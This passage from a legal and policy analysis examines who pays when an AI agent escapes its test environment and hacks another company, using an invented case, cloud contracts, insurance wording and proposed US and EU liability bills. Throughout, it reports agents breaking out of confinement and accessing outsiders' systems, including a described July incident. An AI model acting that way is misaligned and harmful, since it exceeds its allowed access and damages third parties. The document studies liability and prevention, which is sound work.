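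Even a complete graph would not divide the $10 million, because the method has no fixed way to turn weights into percentages. Suppose the Operator's arrow is heavy, the Tenant's is moderate, and the Host's and the Victim's are light. If heavy counts as three points, moderate as two and light as one, the Operator's share is about 43% and the Tenant's about 29%. If heavy counts as six points instead, the shares are the 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% in the invented case. Under several liability, the Operator would owe about $4.3 million on the first scale and $6 million on the second. The graph could help jurors see who did what, but they would still have to decide how much worse the Operator's conduct was than the Tenant's.

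## Applying the contracts and the insurance

In the invented case, the Host owes the Victim $1 million because it ignored a report about the Tenant's open server. Whether the Host ends up bearing that cost depends on its contract with the Tenant and on both firms' insurance. Cloud companies publish lists that divide security tasks between themselves and their customers, but separate clauses in the contract determine who pays.

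### Who has which security task

A shared-responsibility model is a cloud provider's statement of which security tasks are its own and which are the customer's. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one machine among many customers. A customer who rents a virtual server has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. With a storage service such as Amazon S3, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer mainly decides who can access the data.

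Google Cloud divides security work in a similar way. Customers do most of it when they rent infrastructure, share it when they rent a platform for their own applications, and do little when they rent finished software. But they are always responsible for their data and access policies, so requiring a login is the Tenant's task whichever service it rents.

Modal's list is the most relevant to the July attack. Under the current version, customers decide which endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) to expose and how to check who is using them. Customers who run code from strangers are supposed to use Modal's isolation tools and add guardrails, such as limits on outgoing traffic. An earlier version was mostly about backups and recovery, and mentioned access controls only as a way for customers to protect their own data.

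That difference could affect the scope of the Tenant's liability. The earlier wording supports the Tenant's argument that an open server was careless only because it endangered the Tenant's own data. The current wording helps the Victim, because limits on outgoing traffic mainly protect other people. Neither version is dated, so a claimant would have to prove which one applied in July. If Modal rewrote the list after the attack, the usual rule against using later precautions to prove negligence might keep the new wording out of a case against Modal.

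Responsibility for an agent's behaviour is harder to assign. Microsoft divides AI services into three layers. The platform runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs, the application connects the model to data and other software, and the usage layer covers how people use the service. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, so a company that buys a finished assistant is responsible for much less than one that builds its own agent. Microsoft also makes customers who build agents with its tools responsible for ensuring that those agents comply with laws and safety standards.

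Some providers offer sandboxes, which are closed environments for running an agent's code. Alibaba Cloud's *Shared Responsibility* makes the platform responsible for isolation and the user responsible for configuration, permissions and the code inside. Alibaba would therefore be responsible if an agent escaped through a flaw in the isolation, and the user would be responsible if it left through a connection the user had opened. Customers can also host a sandbox themselves. Anthropic's *Security model* then requires them to secure the sandbox, which Anthropic does not inspect, while Anthropic secures the systems that manage the agent's sessions.

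These lists mainly divide work between a provider and its customer, and they don't explicitly assign anyone to protect third parties. The industry group CoSAI (2026) warned in May that unclear boundaries delay incident response and that agents create new accountability problems. Its framework also assigns work to data owners and model providers.

### Whether the list is evidence of reasonable care

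These lists do not bind the Victim, but a court may treat them, like industry practice, as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

The list is stronger evidence against the Tenant than in favour of the Host. A Tenant whose provider had told it to control access can hardly say that it thought someone else was doing so. But the Host wrote the list and has an interest in limiting its own responsibilities. Making the Tenant responsible for logins also doesn't make it reasonable for the Host to ignore a report that a particular server has none. Google Cloud concedes that responsibility for managing incidents is not easy to define, and the invented Host's failure was in managing an incident.

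Google's criticism of the traditional model could help a Victim too. Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration and argues that dividing up the tasks does not help customers enough. Under its "shared fate" approach, it supplies ready-made configurations with its security recommendations switched on, which a Victim could use to show that safer defaults are practical. Modal now lists a setting that blocks endpoints that don't require a login. In a case like Hugging Face's, the claimant would want to know whether that setting existed in July and whether customers had to switch it on themselves.

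### The clauses that decide who pays

Besides caps and indemnities, three kinds of clause affect liability. A disclaimer of warranties limits what the provider promises about its service. An exclusion of damages bars recovery of certain losses, usually including lost profits. Acceptable-use duties forbid certain conduct, and a customer that breaches them may have to pay the provider or lose access.

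The table compares AWS's customer agreement (last updated 1 June 2026), Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (effective May 2026), OpenAI's services agreement (May 2025 version) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (undated). All four cap each party's liability at about twelve months of the customer's fees.

| Provider | What the cap leaves out | Outsiders' claims the customer must cover | Outsiders' claims the provider must cover |
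|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Indemnities | Any claim about the customer's use of the service | Intellectual property |
| Modal | Nothing; indemnities count towards it | Intellectual property, and violations of law related to the customer's data | Intellectual property |
| OpenAI | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | The customer's applications, its content and any use that breaches the agreement | Intellectual property |
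| Anthropic | Indemnities | The customer's inputs, and uses that break Anthropic's policies | Intellectual property |

The last column matters most to an Operator. If an agent built on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic breaks into a stranger's computers, the standard terms give the Operator no indemnity, because the stranger's claim is not about intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also make users responsible for supervising its agents and for what those agents do on their behalf.

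The Operator may even have to indemnify the model provider. An Operator that builds its agent on OpenAI's model has probably created a "customer application", so it may have to cover OpenAI's liability to the Victim as well as its own. Anthropic's indemnity from its customers is narrower, and does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law. An Operator that assigned a lawful task would argue that it had broken no policy. Anthropic could answer that the indemnity still applies because the instructions to the agent were an input.

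Of the cloud providers, AWS has the terms that protect it most broadly. Its customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, authorised or not, except to the extent that AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. They must also pay for the time AWS staff spend answering subpoenas about a third party's claim.

A negligence claim over an open server does not clearly fall under the indemnity that customers give Modal, since the claim is not about intellectual property and may not concern the customer's data. Modal could instead argue breach of contract, because its customers promise not to let outsiders use the service directly. The cap would limit the damages Modal could recover.

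None of these clauses limits what the Victim can recover. AWS's exclusion, for instance, covers only what each party owes "to the other". Even between the parties, courts refuse to enforce some clauses. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's supreme court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. California law governs Modal's agreement and, outside Europe, Anthropic's. In September 2025, AWS amended its indemnity and liability clauses to refer to limits imposed by law. Some bills would void more of these clauses.

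### What the contracts change in the invented case

Suppose the Host's contract has an indemnity like AWS's. The Victim's claim concerns the Tenant's use of the service, so the Host asks the Tenant for the full $1 million. The Tenant can reply that the Host owes this money because it carelessly ignored the report. This is a serious defence because courts in many states require clear wording before they make one firm pay for another's negligence, and AWS's general indemnity does not mention AWS's own negligence.

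If the Host used terms like Modal's, the cap would apply to the indemnity too. The Tenant pays $50,000 a year, so it would owe the Host no more than that, even if it could afford more.

| Indemnity held by the Host | Host's final cost if the Tenant can pay | Host's final cost if the Tenant has nothing left |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped, and covers the Host's own carelessness | Nothing | $1 million |
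| Uncapped, but does not cover the Host's own carelessness | $1 million | $1 million |
| Capped at twelve months' fees, and covers the Host's own carelessness | $950,000 | $1 million |

The Tenant has only $0.5 million and already owes the Victim $2 million. If it has paid the Victim everything it has, the Host's indemnity is worthless. If it goes bankrupt before paying anyone, the indemnity could hurt the Victim. Suppose the Host has paid its $1 million, and the bankruptcy court divides the Tenant's money in proportion to the two debts. The Victim would receive about $333,000 instead of the full $500,000, and the Host would receive the other $167,000 under a contract the Victim never signed.

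The cap matters most when the Tenant is the claimant. Suppose the Tenant spends $300,000 cleaning up after the attack and sues the Host for not passing on the report. The Tenant can recover at most $50,000. Under terms like AWS's, the cap is based only on the fees for the services that gave rise to the liability. If the open server accounted for $6,000 of the Tenant's annual bill, the cap could be $6,000.

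The Operator and the Tenant have no contract, so neither can rely on a cap or an indemnity against the other. If the Operator has paid part of the Tenant's share of the damages, its only claim against the Tenant is for contribution.

An agent could change that by opening an account. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If the agent had signed up with the Host in the Operator's name, the Host could argue that the Operator had accepted the Host's terms, including the indemnity. The Operator would reply that it never authorised the agent to open an account.

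### Which insurance policies might pay

The Victim's best source of money may be its own cyber policy. These policies usually cover the insured company's response costs and lost income after an attack, whether or not anyone else was at fault. Of the hypothetical $10 million loss, such a policy might pay the $3 million that the Victim could probably claim in negligence and the $5 million in response costs, most of which it could not claim. Cyber policies commonly exclude the lost value of trade secrets, so the Victim might still bear the $2 million loss from the copied code.

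The insurer can then take over the Victim's claims against the other firms, a right called subrogation, but those claims are no better than they were in the Victim's hands. The insurer paid $8 million but could probably recover only about $2.7 million in negligence, which is the $3 million minus 10% for the Victim's own fault.

Cyber policies usually also cover some claims by outsiders, and many cover claims that poor security let an attacker use the insured's computers against someone else. If the Tenant had $2 million of this cover, it could pay its whole share. Under several liability, with the full $10 million recoverable, the Victim would then collect $9 million instead of $7.5 million.

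Technology errors and omissions insurance covers claims that a firm's technology or services failed. It suits the Host, which the Victim accuses of handling a report badly. It suits an Operator less well if the agent was an internal tool, because the Operator was not providing a service to anyone. These policies often exclude liability that a firm accepted only by contract. The Tenant's insurer might therefore pay the Victim but refuse to cover what the Tenant owes the Host under the indemnity.

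General liability insurance covers accidental injury and property damage, among other things. It is a poor fit for hacking because standard American policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property. A server that no longer works comes closer to property damage, but a separate exclusion for losses involving data may still apply.

### AI exclusions

Insurers have started to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI, which Verisk defines widely enough to include an agent built on a language model. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions. It applies to almost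 any use, development or deployment of AI.

An exclusion that broad could also affect firms that never ran an agent. A Host's insurer might argue that the Victim's claim arises from somebody's use of AI, even if the Host's only mistake was to ignore a report. A Host should check whether the exclusion is limited to AI the Host itself uses.

Cyber insurers appear more willing to cover AI. In *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*, Garlick (2026) quotes Ed Ventham, a London insurance broker, as saying that most cyber policies already cover AI-related security incidents where businesses use language models in their systems. Ventham said cover is still changing in some areas, including increasingly autonomous AI. Philip James, a lawyer at Browne Jacobson, expects insurers to cover AI with human oversight but to be more cautious about fully autonomous agents.

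An Operator whose agent works overnight unsupervised could therefore have the least cover when it needs cover most. James suggested that detailed instructions about what the agent must not do would affect the cover. OpenAI's July test would be hard to insure on that basis, because its agents were supposed to hack.

### Whether "unauthorised access" includes the insured's own agent

The Victim should easily satisfy this phrase, because it gave the agent no permission to enter. Its insurer might object if the policy defines a hacker as a person. Garlick mentions earlier industry concerns that AI attackers may fall outside existing definitions. Denying coverage for that reason would be odd when the company bought the policy to cover break-ins, and courts generally interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it.

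The Operator has a harder case because cyber policies usually define unauthorised access by reference to the insured's own systems, and the Operator allowed its agent to run on those systems. Its best argument is to compare the agent to a dishonest employee, whose access many policies treat as unauthorised once the employee exceeds what the job allows. Ventham's advice to govern agents "like a privileged employee" fits that comparison, though it concerns security, not policy wording.

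Where a policy covers damage to outsiders from attacks launched from the insured's computers, insurers mostly had hijacked machines in mind. The Operator can argue that its failure to confine the agent was also a security failure, and that the Victim suffered just as it would have if a criminal had taken over the machines. This argument is reasonable, but it would fail if the policy required an outside attacker.

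The Operator could also lose its cover because of what it knew. Policies often exclude claims that arise from problems the company knew about before the policy began, so OpenAI's warnings from May and June would matter for any policy it bought or renewed afterwards. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's wilful act, but negligence does not remove cover. A Victim that succeeds under California's computer-crime statute by proving knowledge might therefore win a larger award that the Operator's insurer refuses to pay.

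### Clauses to ask for now

A careful Host could start by blocking endpoints without a login by default. Its contract could let a Tenant deliberately open one if the Tenant accepts responsibility for it. The Host would then know which servers were open on purpose, and a Tenant could no longer say that it forgot to secure one. The Host also needs the right to disconnect a dangerous server immediately. AWS already reserves the right to suspend customers whose use poses a security risk to any third party. But a Host with this right finds it harder to explain why it did nothing after a report.

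The Host should state whether the indemnity covers the Host's own negligence, and require the Tenant to carry insurance. In the invented case, a $3 million policy would cover the Tenant's $2 million share and the Host's $1 million share, but only if it covered the indemnity. Insurers may want proof that the Tenant's settings are safe. A Google Cloud programme, still in preview, lets customers share data about their cloud security with Munich Re and Allianz to get a quote.

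Both firms would benefit from keeping logs longer. Modal keeps application logs for one day on its cheapest plan and 30 days on the next. Hugging Face announced the July attack three days after it ended, so a customer on the cheapest plan could have lost its logs before anyone asked for them. A contract could require 90 days of connection records and require the Host to preserve them once someone reports an attack.

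An Operator that buys its model should ask the Developer for an indemnity that covers break-ins, at least where a flaw in the model caused them. Developers may refuse unlimited liability, but the two firms could agree on a separate, higher cap for such claims. The Operator also needs access to the agent's logs and a promise that the Developer will warn it promptly after learning that the model has attacked someone elsewhere. Small customers will find these terms hard to get. AWS, for example, can change its standard agreement by posting a new version online.

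Test contractors should have a stricter contract. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to protect the systems and people that handle confidential data. To protect outsiders, the contractor could make different promises: to guarantee that the test network has no route to the internet, to check this before every test, and to report any connection within an hour. For agents in general, Microsoft recommends narrow, short-lived access permissions, audit trails, and human approval before high-risk actions such as sending data outside the company. An Operator could make each recommendation a contractual duty.

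The Operator's insurer should confirm in writing that "unauthorised access" includes access by the Operator's own agent, both to the Operator's systems and to other people's. Without that confirmation, the Operator might still win a dispute over the wording, but the Victim's claim could fall due years before a court decides that dispute. The Operator should also describe its tests and any earlier escapes when it applies for insurance, since an insurer may be able to cancel a policy if the applicant concealed them.

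## Judging the bills that would change the answer

The Trump administration would rather leave AI accidents to the courts than write new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks expect existing liability law to work better. But existing negligence law would probably cover only about $3 million of the Victim's $10 million loss. Eastland also cites legal experts who doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough.

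Several members of Congress have proposed bills to change those laws, but none had passed by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Each proposal's effect on the Victim depends on who may sue and for which losses, whether anyone must have been at fault, who pays first, whether the Tenant and the Host are also liable, and whether a contract can shift the loss. The answers below assume that the Operator bought its agent from a separate Developer.

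### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), numbered S. 2937, in September 2025. It would create a federal claim against a Developer on any of four grounds:

- The Developer designed the AI system carelessly.
- It carelessly failed to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made an express promise about the system that turned out to be false.
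- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the Developer sold or distributed it.

The last ground is strict liability, under which the Developer would have to pay even if it "exercised all possible care" and had never dealt with the claimant.

The bill defines harm to include financial and reputational injury, which would avoid the rule against recovering pure economic loss, so in principle the whole $10 million would count. But the Victim is a company, and the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, has the same list.

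A company could argue that it is covered because the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer" and its definition of a claimant includes any person, companies included. The argument is weak, because the bill defines "person" to include both individuals and corporations, which implies that "individual" is narrower. The omission may be a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it by adding a few words. Until then, the Victim would probably recover nothing under the Act, while a self-employed translator whose files an agent had wiped could claim for lost client invoices as well as family photographs.

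The bill answers one of Ramakrishnan's doubts about product liability, that nobody designs much of an AI model's behaviour. Under the bill, "design" includes the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and any unexpected behaviour. The claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The court can also infer a defect from the type of accident, much as in Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

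The bill may still not cover internal models. Its strict liability ground applies only to a product that the developer has sold or distributed, and the standard for a defective design also applies as of the time of sale or distribution. OpenAI had neither sold nor distributed the main model in the July attack. Hugging Face could reply that the bill defines a developer to include a firm that builds AI for its own use, so Congress must have meant to cover such firms. Even if a court agreed, the clearest evidence against OpenAI concerns how it ran the test, not how it designed the model.

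### When the Operator pays under the AI LEAD Act

An Operator that merely ran its agent carelessly would owe nothing under the Act. It is liable as a Developer only if it substantially modifies the agent or intentionally misuses it, and a use the Developer intended counts as neither. In the invented case, the Operator bears 60% of the fault but gave its agent a lawful task, so the Victim would have no federal claim against the firm most to blame. The Victim could still sue the Operator for negligence under state law, because the Act overrides state law only where the two conflict.

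If the Developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the Operator on request unless the Operator modified or misused the agent. If the Developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the Operator can be liable to the same extent as the Developer would have been. The Operator has a right of indemnity against the Developer, including for legal costs, but that right is worth little if the Developer is insolvent. Whether a careful Operator is liable could therefore depend on the Developer's finances.

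When both firms are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. The phrase contradicts itself, since joint liability is not limited to a firm's own portion. A court would have to decide whether each firm is liable for all of the harm or only for its own portion.

The Tenant and the Host have no obvious place in this scheme. A Developer that paid the whole award might be unable to recover part of it from the Tenant, because the bill provides no right of contribution. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the US Supreme Court refused to create such a right under antitrust statutes that did not mention one.

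The bill's definition of an AI system could unintentionally make some Intermediaries Developers. It includes software that helps carry out actions or decisions by "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)", which describes much ordinary software. JFrog, or a Host that wrote its own cloud platform, might therefore be a Developer too, and unsafe default settings might be a defective design. Judges may read the definition more narrowly because the statute is about AI.

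The bill would also bar a Developer's contract with an Operator from waiving rights or "unreasonably" limiting liability for harm the AI system caused. A cap of twelve months' fees, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use, might be unreasonable for a $10 million loss. It is less clear whether the bill would void a clause that makes the Operator indemnify the Developer, since that clause moves liability instead of limiting it. The bill would not affect an ordinary cloud contract between the Host and the Tenant.

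Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which would help a victim that doesn't know whose agent attacked it. The Act would also apply to lawsuits filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier, so it could cover losses from the July attack.

### Keeping the Operator in the case

The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), written for state legislatures, would classify the most advanced AI models as products and authorise joint and several liability along a model's supply chain. According to the institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), that chain includes developers, distributors and deployers, and each firm's share depends on its actual contribution to the harm. The Victim could therefore sue the Operator without first showing that the Developer was bankrupt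 or abroad.

The model bill is also stricter about contracts between businesses. It would void terms that shift a frontier developer's liability to others, which seems to include both indemnities and caps. Because the bill builds on each state's existing tort law, the Victim could probably still recover only about $3 million unless the state also allowed claims for financial loss.

The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. This duty suits the invented case better than the AI LEAD Act's rule for deployers, because it covers careless confinement of the agent. It would not apply to the Tenant, which neither developed nor deployed the agent.

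### The senators' bill on hacking by agents

On 29 September 2026, the day before he chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to them. Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, but later the same day Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced it.

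The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes different standards for Operators and Developers. An Operator would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A Developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The Developer's standard is much closer to ordinary negligence than to the "reckless design" that Hawley announced.

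Either version would remove the main obstacle to Hugging Face's CFAA claim, which is that nobody at OpenAI intended the access. The change would be especially large for Developers. The CFAA now bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so the new rule would need to override that bar.

In the hypothetical case, the Operator had no warning that its agent might hack, so it would probably owe nothing under the new rule. The Victim would have a stronger claim against the Developer if the agent was capable of break-ins and lacked reasonable safeguards. The Victim could claim about $8 million, as under the existing CFAA. The Tenant and the Host neither ran nor built the agent, so the amendment would not apply to them.

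Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told the hearing that criminal law has a role but that its intent requirement was written with humans in mind. He suggested that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices and state tort law could also hold companies accountable. He still urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which neither version of the Hawley–Murphy bill would do.

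### Two drafts aimed at Developers

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties such as the Victim to sue AI developers.

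A separate discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, has one Republican backer. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

"Unintended" could be the most important word in that rule. In the invented case, nobody at either firm wanted a break-in, so the agent's action was unintended on any reading. But if a criminal used the same agent to attack the Victim, the outcome would depend on whose intent the word refers to. The Developer would have to pay if it means the Developer's intent, but if it means the user's, the Victim would have a claim only against a criminal who may never be found.

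Both drafts place liability on the Developer first, which helps a Victim if the Developer is rich and the Operator is not. How much they would help a hacked company depends on whether they cover financial loss. A right to sue without proving carelessness is worth only about $3 million to the Victim if damages are still limited to harm to its own servers.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

European companies face a similar gap, because the EU's new product liability directive lets only human beings claim. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made claims easier to prove for any victim, including a company. National law would still have determined liability, including what counted as fault and which losses to compensate.

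One rule let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Another required courts to presume a causal link between the defendant's breach of a duty of care and the AI system's conduct if the claimant showed that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, that the breach had probably influenced the system's conduct, and that this conduct had caused the damage. The defendant could rebut the presumption.

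In the invented case, the Victim would have had to prove that the Operator confined its agent carelessly, but not exactly how the poor confinement led the agent to break in. An ordinary office agent probably would not have been high-risk, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. For such an agent, the court would have presumed causation only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. Whether the Victim could recover the $10 million would have depended on the country. Germany's main negligence provision does not protect purely financial interests, while French law can compensate such losses.

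The Commission gave up on the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and lawmakers. Members of the European Parliament are now split over reviving it. Opponents can argue that the product liability directive already makes AI claims easier to prove, but that directive doesn't help a hacked company. Andrea Bertolini's 2025 study for the Parliament recommended going further than the old proposal by making a single operator strictly liable for harm from a high-risk system. Victims would then not have to work out which of several firms made the mistake, although they would still have to find out whose agent harmed them.

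### Immunity in return for audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes the opposite approach, in which a company receives immunity from liability if it submits to measures such as third-party audits and public disclosure. In principle, immunity encourages the company to be open about its practices. It would also ease Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating risks.

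The Victim would bear the cost of that openness. Suppose an audited firm built and ran the agent, so the immunity covers the Operator's 60% share. In a several-liability state that still let jurors assign fault to the immune firm, the Victim would bear $8.5 million of the loss, even if the full $10 million was recoverable. The Victim would bear the same amount if nobody had ever identified the Operator.

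An audit could also miss the mistake that led to the harm. An auditor who examined OpenAI's models and written procedures in the spring might have approved both, and the staff on call would still have let the test continue on 27 June. A better bill would treat the audit as evidence of reasonable care and let a claimant rebut it with evidence of such a mistake.

The RISE Act, a Senate bill, is narrower. According to its text on congress.wiki, it would give developers immunity for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client, provided the developer publishes and maintains documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes. The bill requires no audit, and recklessness or wilful misconduct ends the immunity. If the Operator were an accounting firm whose agent broke in while preparing a client's tax return, the Developer might claim immunity,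 although a court could doubt that a break-in is just an "error". The firm would have no immunity.

### A fund that pays without proof of fault

A compensation fund would pay the Victim without a lawsuit over who was careless. The European Parliament suggested one for robots in a February 2017 resolution. The fund would have paid for damage that insurance did not cover, and it might have limited the liability of makers, owners or users who contributed. The United States already has such a scheme for vaccine injuries. Patients don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

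For AI agents, the greatest advantage of a fund would be speed. If a fund had covered all attacks by AI agents, Hugging Face could have claimed on it as soon as it announced the break-in, but it could not have sued until it had a defendant.

A compensation fund financed by a levy on AI companies would be hard to design. If every AI company paid the same levy, careful ones would subsidise careless ones, unless the fund could recover its payments from the firms at fault. One very large attack could also empty the fund. A harmed company with a good cyber policy already has similar protection, since its insurer might pay about $8 million of the $10 million loss regardless of fault. The fund would do more for individuals and small firms that have no such policy.

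### The invented case under each proposal

The amounts in the table are rough and ignore any reduction for the Victim's own carelessness.

| Proposal | Could the Victim, a company, claim? | Must it prove fault? | Who pays first | Loss it could claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Probably not | Not if the agent was defective when sold | Developer, or the Operator as its stand-in | Nothing as drafted; up to $10 million if companies could sue |
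| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Probably | A defect, but not necessarily carelessness | Developer, distributor or Operator | About $3 million, unless the state covers financial loss |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes | Yes, with a lower standard for the Developer | Probably the Developer | About $8 million |
| CLAIM Act draft | Probably, as a third party | Unclear | Developer | Unclear |
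| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably, as a third party | Possibly not | Developer | Unclear |
| Withdrawn EU directive | Yes | Yes, with help on causation | Whichever firm was at fault | Depends on the country |
| Immunity for audited Developers | Yes, but not against the Developer | Yes | Operator | About $3 million |
| No-fault fund | Only if the fund accepts companies | No | The fund | Perhaps $8 million, up to the fund's limit |

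None of these proposals focuses mainly on the Tenant or the Host. A Victim whose best claim is against a careless Intermediary would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law, under which it can be difficult to establish a duty and recover financial loss. The first two proposals are the only ones in the table known to restrict contracts, and both mainly protect firms that buy AI from a Developer.

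### Objections and replies

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. It pointed to the Act's broad definition of harm, which includes emotional distress and some distortions of a person's behaviour. Durbin replied in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley) that companies should "keep innovating, but do it responsibly", which doesn't address the definition. Congress could remove emotional distress from it without weakening a hacked company's claim, because the company's losses are financial.

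At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. The AI LEAD Act partly meets this concern by applying to foreign developers too. Before offering an AI system in the United States, they would have to name someone there to receive legal papers. A foreign company with no American assets could still ignore a judgment, and the American Operator would then have to bear the liability in its place.

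Another objection is that new legislation is unnecessary because judges can adapt the old rules. At the hearing, Ohm praised the common law's flexibility in handling new situations. Courts may well adapt negligence rules to AI agents. They are less likely to abandon the rule on financial loss, which they have applied for about a century, and they cannot ignore the CFAA's requirement of intent.

Murphy wants to punish executives, possibly with prison, when their companies' agents hack others. Prison is a harsh penalty for failing to adopt safeguards that a jury later considers reasonable, especially while nobody agrees on what those safeguards are. Congress could keep the lower standard for compensation but require recklessness for a criminal conviction.

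The hardest cases involve models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run on their own hardware and strip of safeguards. Under ordinary product liability, a developer that gives a model away is probably not liable. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability ground covers "sale or distribution", so it could include free models. The Act gives developers a defence if a substantial modification was the only cause of the harm, but not if they could reasonably have anticipated the modification. Developers know that people remove safeguards, so the defence might fail when someone has done so.

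A company that earns nothing from a model cannot cover such claims by raising the price, so it may decide not to publish the model. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks such models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Strict liability for everything strangers do with a free model could have nearly the same effect as a ban.

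A negligence rule would be easier on these developers, since they would be liable only if publishing the model was unreasonable given what people were likely to do with it. The AI LEAD Act would also be hard on firms that use such models. An American Operator that downloaded a model from a Chinese developer beyond the reach of American courts could be strictly liable for the model's defects, even if it had never changed the model and had no way to find the defects.

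## Working out what each rule makes firms spend on safety

A rule that compensates the Victim fully can still be bad if it gives firms little reason to prevent the next attack. *The Costs of Accidents*, a reassessment of law professor Guido Calabresi's book of the same name, recalls that until about 1960 people thought the only economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Calabresi asked how to reduce the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them, spreading losses and running the courts. Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that he proposed replacing fault with strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost.

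### An example with two precautions

Suppose the agent in the invented case has a 10% chance each year of attacking the Victim through the Tenant's server and causing the $10 million loss. The Operator can spend $300,000 a year on better confinement and monitoring. The Tenant can spend $20,000 a year to check that all its servers require a login. The expected yearly loss is the chance of an attack that year multiplied by $10 million.

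| Who takes its precaution | Chance of an attack | Spending on precautions | Expected loss | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Operator only | 4% | $300,000 | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Tenant only | 6% | $20,000 | $600,000 | $620,000 |
| Both | 2% | $320,000 | $200,000 | $520,000 |

The best outcome is for both firms to act. The Tenant is the cheaper avoider because it pays $5,000 for each percentage point of risk it removes, while the Operator pays $50,000. If only the Tenant were liable, however, the Operator would do nothing and the total cost would be $620,000. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that looking for a single cheapest avoider makes sense only if one party's precaution can prevent the accident by itself. Neither firm's precaution can do that here.

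The calculations below assume that each firm knows these figures, cares only about its own expected costs and decides without consulting the other.

### Strict liability and free riding

With no liability, neither firm acts, because a precaution costs money and saves the firm nothing.

If the Operator alone is strictly liable, it takes its precaution whether or not the Tenant does. This cuts the Operator's yearly cost from $1 million to $700,000 if the Tenant takes no precaution, and from $600,000 to $500,000 if the Tenant takes one. The Tenant owes no damages, so it takes no precaution, and the total yearly cost is $700,000.

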